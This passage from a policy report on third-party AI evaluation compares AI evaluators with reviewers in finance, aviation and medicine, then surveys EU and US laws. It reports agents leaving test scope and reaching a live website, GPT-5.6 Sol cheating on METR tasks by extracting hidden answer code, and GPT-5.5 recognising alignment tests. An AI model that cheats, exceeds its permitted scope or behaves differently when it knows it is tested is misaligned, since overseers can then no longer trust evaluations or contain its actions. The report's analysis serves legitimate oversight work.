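- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task often look for another way to succeed.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment.
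- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

These are sensible requirements, and Anthropic says it follows them too. But a government that relied on Anthropic to enforce them would depend on the developer for the evaluator's competence as well as for access to the model. Anthropic was also slow to see the problem. Its company-wide security effort began in April, and it admits this missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

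Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes another incident involving an impossible task. In October, the evaluator Trajectory Labs gave agents the task and told them never to give up, and the agents probed Epoch AI's live website for answers that didn't exist. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy, but they twice got back to the real site. Both organisations published reports, though no regulator required it. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators obtain consent before testing, monitor the tests as they run and report fully afterwards.

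Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. This may well be true of Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs, but this incentive can't work when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion, as in at least two of Anthropic's three cases.

Governments' own evaluators can fail in similar ways. In late July, UK AISI ran 122 hacking tests with internet access deliberately switched on and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 of the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI had not told the agents what internet use was allowed, and considers this a possible cause. The first of these actions occurred on 25 July. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Like Irregular, UK AISI made a mistake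 in setting up its test, but it found the mistake in three days instead of three months because it was monitoring the traffic.

Evaluators also have to prevent hackers from stealing their access to models. METR reports that hackers systematically probed its public-facing systems in May 2026, possibly to get access to advanced models. METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off and disclosed it. A less open evaluator could have kept the attack secret, and a government would then have had no reason to question the evaluator's security.

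It isn't clear that anyone would have told a government about Irregular's fault before the public learned of it. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they notified regulators. Casar asked when Anthropic's own rules required it to report incidents to the government, and he thought Anthropic didn't fully answer. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for notifying people of incidents, but its statement doesn't mention regulators.

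A government could rely only on evaluators that promise to report any serious fault within a few days to every government that used their results. The evaluators' contracts with developers would have to allow this. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California has begun to write standards for evaluators and to create a registry of them. A registry would at least give officials a list of evaluators to ask.

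Governments could also test evaluators' competence directly. Testing laboratories in other fields analyse samples whose contents the test organiser already knows. A government could similarly train a hidden weakness into a model, send the model to several evaluators and see which of them found it. Success would not prove that an evaluator could find every other kind of weakness, but repeated failure would be a strong reason not to rely on an evaluator when it reports finding none.

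### One model, three estimates

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem because the model often cheated. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, but the model exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

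The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves six without cheating, cheats on eight and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The model's time horizon is therefore below, at or above 40 hours, depending only on how the evaluator scores cheating.

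Each rule has reasonable arguments in its favor. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard practice, and it prevents a model from getting credit for work it didn't do. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it may lack, although finding an exploit is also a skill, and possibly a dangerous one. Dropping the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

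A system card that quoted only 11.3 hours would make the model look unremarkable, while one that quoted only 270 hours would suggest an enormous advance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lower figure roughly matched that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Adding the confidence interval for the lower figure wouldn't help much, because the interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule, and both other estimates fall outside it. METR wrote that it did not consider any of the figures "a robust measurement", and a card that omitted this warning would misrepresent the evaluation whichever figure it quoted.

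METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but it depended more on the developer's data than a reader would expect from an outside test. A government should give this conclusion less weight than a successful measurement by METR.

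METR also took some reassurance from the misbehaviour that it and OpenAI had detected, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch fairly open cheating and concealment, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. This argument is weaker than the capability finding, because OpenAI could share only the incidents it had noticed. METR recognised that if future models misbehaved less, they might be either better aligned or better at avoiding detection, and it thought an ordinary evaluation before release couldn't establish which.

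### Other ways to measure the wrong thing

Unlike cheating, which raises a model's score, weak elicitation lowers it. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by improving the prompt, letting the model retry or giving it better software. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by UK AISI in which a tenfold increase in the token budget improved hacking performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have reported only what the model could do with that many tokens, and a patient attacker might use more.

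Refusals can lower a score too. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 42% when refusals count as failures. Leaving out the refusals gives 60%, but that figure is reliable only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. Models tend to refuse the most dangerous requests, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it showed little sign of deliberate underperformance. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The model might therefore not behave as well in situations it believed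 were real.

Even the right version of a model can run badly. *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power. The Network advises evaluators to compare a small trial with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, but an evaluator that investigated only when its scores were lower than the developer's would tend to correct only the errors that lowered its scores, and its results would drift towards the developer's figures.

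Careful testing can reduce all these errors, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

### What evaluators should report

OpenAI published its guidance in May 2026, and the governments' International Network completed its own in July. They overlap a good deal.

| Subject | OpenAI | International Network |
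|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State whether the test estimates a capability, checks safeguards or compares models | Define the objective and the capability before testing |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, surrounding software and safeguards | Version, provider, settings, and whether safeguards were on |
| Effort | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Reasoning effort, number of trials, and the settings tried and discarded |
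| Cheating | Explain the checks, and how confirmed cases affected the score | Scan and read transcripts; keep full logs |
| Test recognition | Explain the checks and any effect on the score | Report it when a model voices it, and discuss its effect |
| Uncertainty | Not in its list of required details | Standard errors or intervals |
| Left out | Tests of misalignment and behavioural tendencies | Agents, safeguards, behavioural tendencies and interpretation of results |

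OpenAI's guidance is more useful for cases like GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asks evaluators to show how much a result depends on decisions such as how to handle cheating. It gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, where human review of cheating cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about six.

The Network is stricter about statistics. It wants evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because a prompt tuned on particular questions will score too high on them. It also asks them to check automated grading against human judgement. But it deals mainly with automated tests that others have already designed. Irregular's simulations and METR's long software tasks involve agents, so they fall outside its stated scope, though the Network says many of its practices also apply to them.

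A government reading OpenAI's guidance should keep in mind that the company is itself under evaluation. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding product. This makes some sense because many users will reach the models that way, but it also gives OpenAI a say in how outsiders measure them. OpenAI also urges evaluators to try harder to bring out dangerous abilities, which would make its models look riskier. That advice isn't entirely against its interests, since high scores can also help sell a model.

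The list of report details in OpenAI's guidance omits who paid for the evaluation, what access the developer refused and what the developer changed before publication. These omissions are the clearest sign of OpenAI's position. AEF-1 and Audit Cards cover some of this, so a government could combine them with OpenAI's technical list. It would also have to add a duty to report containment failures. Neither OpenAI nor the Network asks for this, although the first Irregular incident had already happened when OpenAI published its guidance.

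## What happened when other regulators relied on company-paid reviewers?

Regulators in finance, aviation and medicine have relied for decades on reviewers paid by the companies they review. Some missed problems that ruined investors or killed people. After most of these failures, regulators let companies keep paying the reviewers but took more control over who could review them, inspected the reviewers more closely and sometimes made them easier to punish. The results have been mixed.

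### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators had written these ratings into their rules. For example, money market funds could buy only highly rated debt, and insurers needed less capital to back highly rated bonds than low-rated ones.

The bank that assembled a mortgage security chose and paid the credit rating agency that rated it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get a AAA rating from one agency would go to another. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

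The rules made this conflict of interest worse, because an investor who doubted a AAA rating might still want it to satisfy the regulator.

One of several remedies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was section 939A, which required every federal agency to remove credit ratings from its regulations and substitute another standard, according to the *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011). The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) lists three substitutes that regulators chose, each with challenges: definitions of creditworthiness, regulatory models, and outside firms other than rating agencies. The third still leaves the regulator relying on an outside firm.

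Removing ratings from regulations was slow work. Lizarraga (2023), then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was still voting to remove them from one of the agency's regulations 13 years after the Act. Mollengarden also sees a mismatch between the problem and the remedy. Congress was worried that investors relied too much on ratings, but it deleted the ratings from regulations, so an investor with no better source of information could go on using them.

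Congress also considered taking the choice of rating agency away from the issuer. Section 939F, often called the Franken amendment, told the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign an agency to each new structured product, such as a mortgage security. The SEC then had to set up such a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which left it a lot of discretion. The law firm Orrick reports that the SEC's staff compared three options in 2012: assigning agencies, amending an existing rule, and paying agencies differently. The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

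An assignment system would also have had few agencies to choose from. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products.

Inspection became stricter. SEC staff must now examine every registered credit rating agency at least once a year and publish a summary of what they find. But the SEC (2012) identified agencies in its summary only as "large" or "small", so investors couldn't tell which agency had a given problem.

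Dodd-Frank's attempt to increase credit rating agencies' liability largely failed. The law exposed the agencies to lawsuits as experts if an issuer included their ratings, with their consent, in the documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to consent, and new sales of some securities stalled. The SEC then allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. The agencies could refuse because the market couldn't function without them. AI evaluators might respond the same way if a government suddenly made them liable for their findings.

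### When the investor pays

US state insurance regulators kept ratings in their rules and decide how much capital an insurer must hold partly from the ratings of its bonds. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) describe this system in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, written for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators. They acknowledge that the NAIC's only criterion for a rating provider is registration with the SEC, so regulators rely on rating agencies "with no oversight".

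Some insurers now buy private letter ratings, which only the paying party receives. As investors, these insurers lose money when a bond defaults, so one might expect the ratings to be strict. Earlier research found that investor-paid ratings were more conservative than issuer-paid ones.

In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners proposed new capital charges that would cost some US life insurers much more than others. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that the insurers that stood to lose most increased their use of private ratings more than the rest. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, reaching $478 billion in 2025, about 8% of their general account assets.

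Drexler and Polacek then compared these bonds with publicly rated ones of the same grade. The privately rated bonds defaulted more often, by the equivalent of one step, or "notch", on the rating scale overall and three notches among the safer, investment-grade bonds. Buyers also demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield. Part of that extra yield compensated them for the difficulty of selling the bonds rather than for the risk of default, so the yield alone would have exaggerated how generous the ratings were.

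The insurers wanted high ratings because the regulator gave them something valuable in return. The same could happen in AI even if developers stopped paying evaluators. If a government skipped its own test whenever a commissioned evaluator gave a model a clean report, developers that wanted to avoid the test would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Customers that could deploy only models with a clean report might want a lenient evaluator too. A government could reduce this pressure by testing some models at random, whatever the evaluator had reported.

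According to The Royal Gazette, NAIC staff had earlier compared their own ratings of 109 securities with private ratings of the same securities and found the private ratings three notches higher on average. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports a gap of 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. In 17 cases, the difference was enough to move a security from high-yield to investment grade. The NAIC retracted the review after the industry objected.

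Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to challenge an individual bond rating. Its staff ask the insurers that hold the bond for information, rate the bond themselves and recommend rejecting the agency's rating only if theirs differs by at least three notches. A panel of regulators then decides. This process would miss much of what the earlier review found, since the average gap at larger agencies was less than three notches. It is also slow by the standards of AI, because insurers can take up to 90 days just to answer the request for information, longer than the time between the releases of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

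The NAIC also wants to vet the agencies themselves. Hilton (2026), in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*, reports that the NAIC received about 90 pages of objections and will take no action until it has revised the plan. In one objection, S&P warned that agencies would start to copy each other if regulators penalised them for disagreeing. A government that judged AI evaluators by how well they agreed could similarly penalise the only one that had found a real danger.

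### Aircraft certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. Congress allows it to delegate some checks to the manufacturer. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees examined Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and paid these employees and decided on their promotions, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. Because the reviewers worked for Boeing, this was closer to self-assessment than any commissioned AI evaluation is.

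Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA staff were relying on their understanding of an earlier version and didn't know how much it had changed. Similarly, a government that relies on an evaluation of an early version of an AI model may not know how much the model has changed since.

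An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, worked. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information. The committee had also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

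The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer proposes for this work, and it assigns them advisers from its own staff.
- Managers who interfere with these employees' decisions can face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including later changes.
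- Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last requirement is a useful model for AI. The FAA doesn't repeat all of Boeing's work, but it checks the assumption that much of the work depends on. A government could do the same with an AI evaluation by checking, for example, whether a safety claim assumes that nobody can remove the safeguards.

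The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that left less room for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it in place. The accident shows that fixing one kind of delegated check leaves others untouched, though it doesn't show that the new rules for reviewing designs had failed, because the error was in manufacturing.

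The FAA could take back some of the authority it had given Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. A government that only reads a system card has no comparable power, because it never controlled the developer's evaluation.

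### Breast implants and notified bodies

In the European Union, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has designated to assess such products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for about 300,000 or more women worldwide. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, which PIP used to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and a French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

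TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system, mostly on paper. It did not test the implants or look at PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. These omissions are enough to explain the failure, though being paid by PIP may also have made TÜV Rheinland less curious. An evaluator who reads only the documents an AI company prepared could easily make the same mistake.

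Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body had to pay compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017 but allowed another case to continue in 2020. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

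These lawsuits took more than ten years, which is too slow to correct an evaluator whose next report is due in a month. The 2017 ruling also gives notified bodies an incentive to look less closely, because their duty to investigate begins only once there are warning signs, and a less careful reviewer will see fewer of them. A law on AI evaluators could avoid this by listing the checks they must always carry out.

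The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and replaced them with a new regulation that took effect in 2021. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help assess each notified body before its own country designates it. A notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but they can't apply to several at once and must disclose whether another has refused them, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

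The reform also caused a shortage of notified bodies. By May 2021, only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation, far fewer than under the old rules. Manufacturers couldn't get appointments, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. As a result, some products stayed on the market for years with certificates issued under the old system, which the EU had judged inadequate. Governments that set stricter standards for AI evaluators could face a similar choice between waiting for stricter reviews and accepting weaker ones, and they would start with far fewer evaluators.

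### Company audits

Companies that sell shares to the public pay outside auditors to check their accounts. Until 2002, the US accounting profession mostly supervised itself. The energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work that year.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors, but it gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients a range of other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and required audit firms to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.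 Companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through mandatory fees, so they can't cut off its funding by refusing to pay. The SEC oversees the PCAOB's budget, so the government can still cut it.

Inspectors record the most serious problems in Part I.A of their reports, where they list audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Each year the PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits that had such a deficiency. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest figures, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026:

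| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, gives an average deficiency rate of 13% for the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at these six firms. For all inspected firms, including smaller ones, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

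A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence to say the accounts were right, though they may have been. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The samples are also small, with 64 audits at each of the Big Four. Deloitte's 5% is three audits and KPMG's 13% is eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

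EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the board may have removed findings its inspectors had proposed, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8%, whereas the recent trend would have brought it to between 14% and 17%. The post puts the chance of such a drop through luck alone at about one in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. An audit firm can challenge a draft finding before the board, and the law keeps that process secret.

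According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's deficiency rate was only 12% in 2020, so a low figure isn't unprecedented. But the rate rose to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, after the SEC had removed the PCAOB's chairman and installed a new board. The four firms' audits seem unlikely to have become twice as bad in two years, so the rate probably depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as on audit quality.

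Enforcement has also weakened. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 cases against auditors that the PCAOB completed in 2025 before its leadership changed in July, and five afterwards. Over 98% of the year's penalties in these cases came before the change.

Governments that create a similar inspector for AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty in interpreting its results. They could reduce this difficulty by publishing how many draft findings the inspector dropped after objections, and by having inspectors re-examine some old cases each year to check whether their standards have changed.

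### The UK's skilled-person reviews

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review whenever it has doubts about a financial firm. It sets the scope and requires a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm. Kalkar and colleagues note that either the firm or the FCA can appoint the skilled person and that the firm pays in both cases. If the firm appoints them, the FCA must approve the choice, and the contract must allow the skilled person to cooperate with the FCA.

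These terms would solve several problems in AI evaluation. OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood Research could investigate after the Hugging Face attack. In a skilled-person review, the regulator would have decided, and OpenAI would still have paid. The investigators could also have spoken to the regulator without first getting OpenAI's permission.

The public doesn't automatically benefit from these reports, which normally stay confidential. In 2014 the FCA commissioned one on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. The reviewers found widespread mistreatment and delivered their report in 2016, but the FCA published only a summary. The affected customers couldn't read the full text until a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018, well over a year after the FCA received it.

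These reviews also begin only after someone becomes suspicious. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a government using them for AI would have to define what justifies ordering one. A serious incident or a refusal to give an evaluator the evidence it requested would be natural triggers, but neither helps with a dangerous model that has so far behaved well.

### What regulators kept and what they changed

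Companies still pay in all five arrangements. The main differences are in who controls the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who checks it | Main threat to a bad reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agency | Usually the issuer, from a registered list | SEC, every year | Fines and lawsuits, though the 2010 expert liability had little effect |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing, with FAA approval of each person | FAA | Loss of delegated authority |
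| Notified body | Manufacturer, from a designated list | National authority, with experts from other countries | Loss of designation; damages in some countries |
| Company auditor | Independent directors, from registered firms | PCAOB | Fines, a ban on auditing public companies, lawsuits |
| Skilled person | FCA, or the firm with FCA approval | FCA | Rejection for future reviews |

Only the skilled-person review lets the regulator choose the reviewer. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under a package of changes that included random assignment and central payment. The SEC was legally required to consider a similar system for credit ratings but did not adopt one. Regulators may have had practical reasons to let companies choose their reviewers, or companies may have fought hardest to keep that power. None of these cases can show how well independent assignment would work for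 AI.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund like Koivula and Tlaie's to choose and pay AI evaluators, but with mandatory company contributions. Their proposal goes further than the PCAOB model, in which fees pay for the inspector but each company still pays its own auditor. They also cite drug approval, where US drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews their trial results itself and decides whether to approve the drug. A government could fund its own AI evaluators this way and need fewer commissioned by developers, though its budget for them would then depend partly on the industry.

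### Where AI differs

Reviewers in other industries eventually build a record of how often they were right. Fitch asked the NAIC to judge rating agencies by how often the bonds they rated had defaulted, which is possible because defaults can be observed. AI evaluators have no comparable record for the worst dangers. If an evaluator says that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon and nobody builds one, the evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried. Governments would have to test evaluators in other ways, such as giving them models with hidden faults to find.

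Losing a single reviewer would also matter more in AI evaluation than in auditing. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the five largest audit firms to four, and regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another. Only two or three evaluators can test AI for some dangers. A government's threat to ban one for poor work might not be credible, because the government would have hardly anyone else to turn to. A threat to suspend it from one subject, or to have a second evaluator repeat its next few tests, would be more credible.

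The PCAOB's inspectors can call an audit deficient because they have detailed standards to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. But they describe the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent", and an inspector can't enforce a standard that nobody has agreed on. When METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, an inspector could have checked whether METR explained its choice, but not whether the choice was correct.

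AI models also change much faster than the things other regulators review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The PCAOB published its 2025 results seven and a half months after the year ended. In that time, a developer releasing a model every 60 days would release three. An inspector of AI evaluators would need to report within weeks or focus on things that change more slowly, such as whether evaluators keep complete records.

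Because there are so few evaluations, an inspector with a few skilled staff could examine all of the reports (METR lists 15, for example), whereas the PCAOB has to sample audits. An annual deficiency rate would mean little with so few reports, since one more failure among 15 would raise it by about seven percentage points. The inspector would do better to publish a short account of each evaluation, naming the evaluator and saying what it got wrong.

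## What do current laws and government programmes require or accept?

In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state with a broad safety law for the most advanced AI models, after California and New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). None of the three states requires an outsider to test a model before release. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety rules, not how dangerous its models are. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code promise to commission outside evaluations, with two exceptions.

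### Who chooses, who pays and who reads the report

Several US laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table compares the main US and European rules. "Client" means the company being assessed.

| Instrument | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Test of independence | Who receives the full report |
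|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | Independent of every AI provider | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Left to the parties | External and independent, with further tests of expertise and security | AI Office, as far as confidentiality terms allow |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to results | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
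| California SB 813, for IVOs | Client | Client, at market rates | No operational or management dependence on the client; no pay tied to results | Client; no duty to give it to the state |
| California AB 1405, for registered auditors | Client | Client | No tie likely to impair independence; no seeking a job with the client during the audit | Client |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Developer for the yearly audit; the Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Developer may pay the yearly auditor | No financial interest for auditors; independence from the AI industry for IVOs | Commerce Department for IVO reports, under rules on redaction |

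Only Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets a government choose the evaluator. Under the other rules, a government can at most approve a list of evaluators, and a developer can still look for the most lenient one on it. The ban on pay that depends on results changes little, because evaluators such as Apollo Research already refuse such pay.

In Illinois and California, the state does not routinely receive the evaluator's full report. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending it to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators at the same time, and also to the regulator or a court if the developer has to fix something. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer would gain nothing by withholding documents.

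### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 92, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, may evaluate such a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

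In the first situation, the Act effectively requires the AI Office to review a developer's documents, including any commissioned evaluations, before running its own tests. If the Office can settle its questions about compliance from these documents, it has no reason under that heading to run a test. How much it relies on commissioned evaluations therefore depends on how readily its staff accept the documents as sufficient.

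The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the company under investigation. A specialist who advised one developer could therefore be ineligible to evaluate another. The Commission would also have to decide whether METR counts as independent, since it receives free tokens and has a team inside Anthropic.

Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to commission qualified independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They don't have to do so if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been assessed. They are also exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is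 acceptable.

The first exception saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer compares the models itself, and without an outside test, a mistake in that comparison might go unnoticed.

The second exception is easier to misuse. A developer could offer evaluators a week of access, demand the right to approve their report, receive no acceptable applications and then claim that nobody was available. The code requires the developer to justify the missing evaluation in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The Office should also ask for the terms of the call for applications and the names of the evaluators who declined.

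A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes 56 calendar days, and only 60 days separated the releases of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that releases models at that pace would need standing arrangements with evaluators, because it could hardly search for one before each release.

Signatories must also give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't describe what any of them involves. They match these standards to their own three access levels. On their reading, a developer could meet the best-practice standard by letting evaluators only prompt the model and see its answers, and by giving them minimal information about it. The state of the art would include limited access to the model's internal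 signals and substantial information about it. The AI Office isn't bound by this interpretation, but until it adopts one, two developers could both claim to give appropriate access while one gives far more than the other.

The code asks developers to send the AI Office any available reports from their external evaluators, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A developer whose contract makes every result confidential, as in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, could use that as an excuse to send only its own summary. But the developer could waive its own confidentiality rights, so the Office should treat a refusal as a choice and ask for the reason.

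Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did when the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can try to show compliance in other ways and hasn't promised to commission a third-party evaluation.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their approach to using third parties, and the report they publish with a new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much the same. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states that neither law requires yearly audits.

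Developers can easily meet a duty to describe outside involvement. Anthropic's sentence about external testing in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card might well satisfy the requirement if it also named the evaluators, but a government would learn very little from it about access, payment or editing. METR's separate note was much more useful, and no state law required METR to write it.

### The Illinois audits

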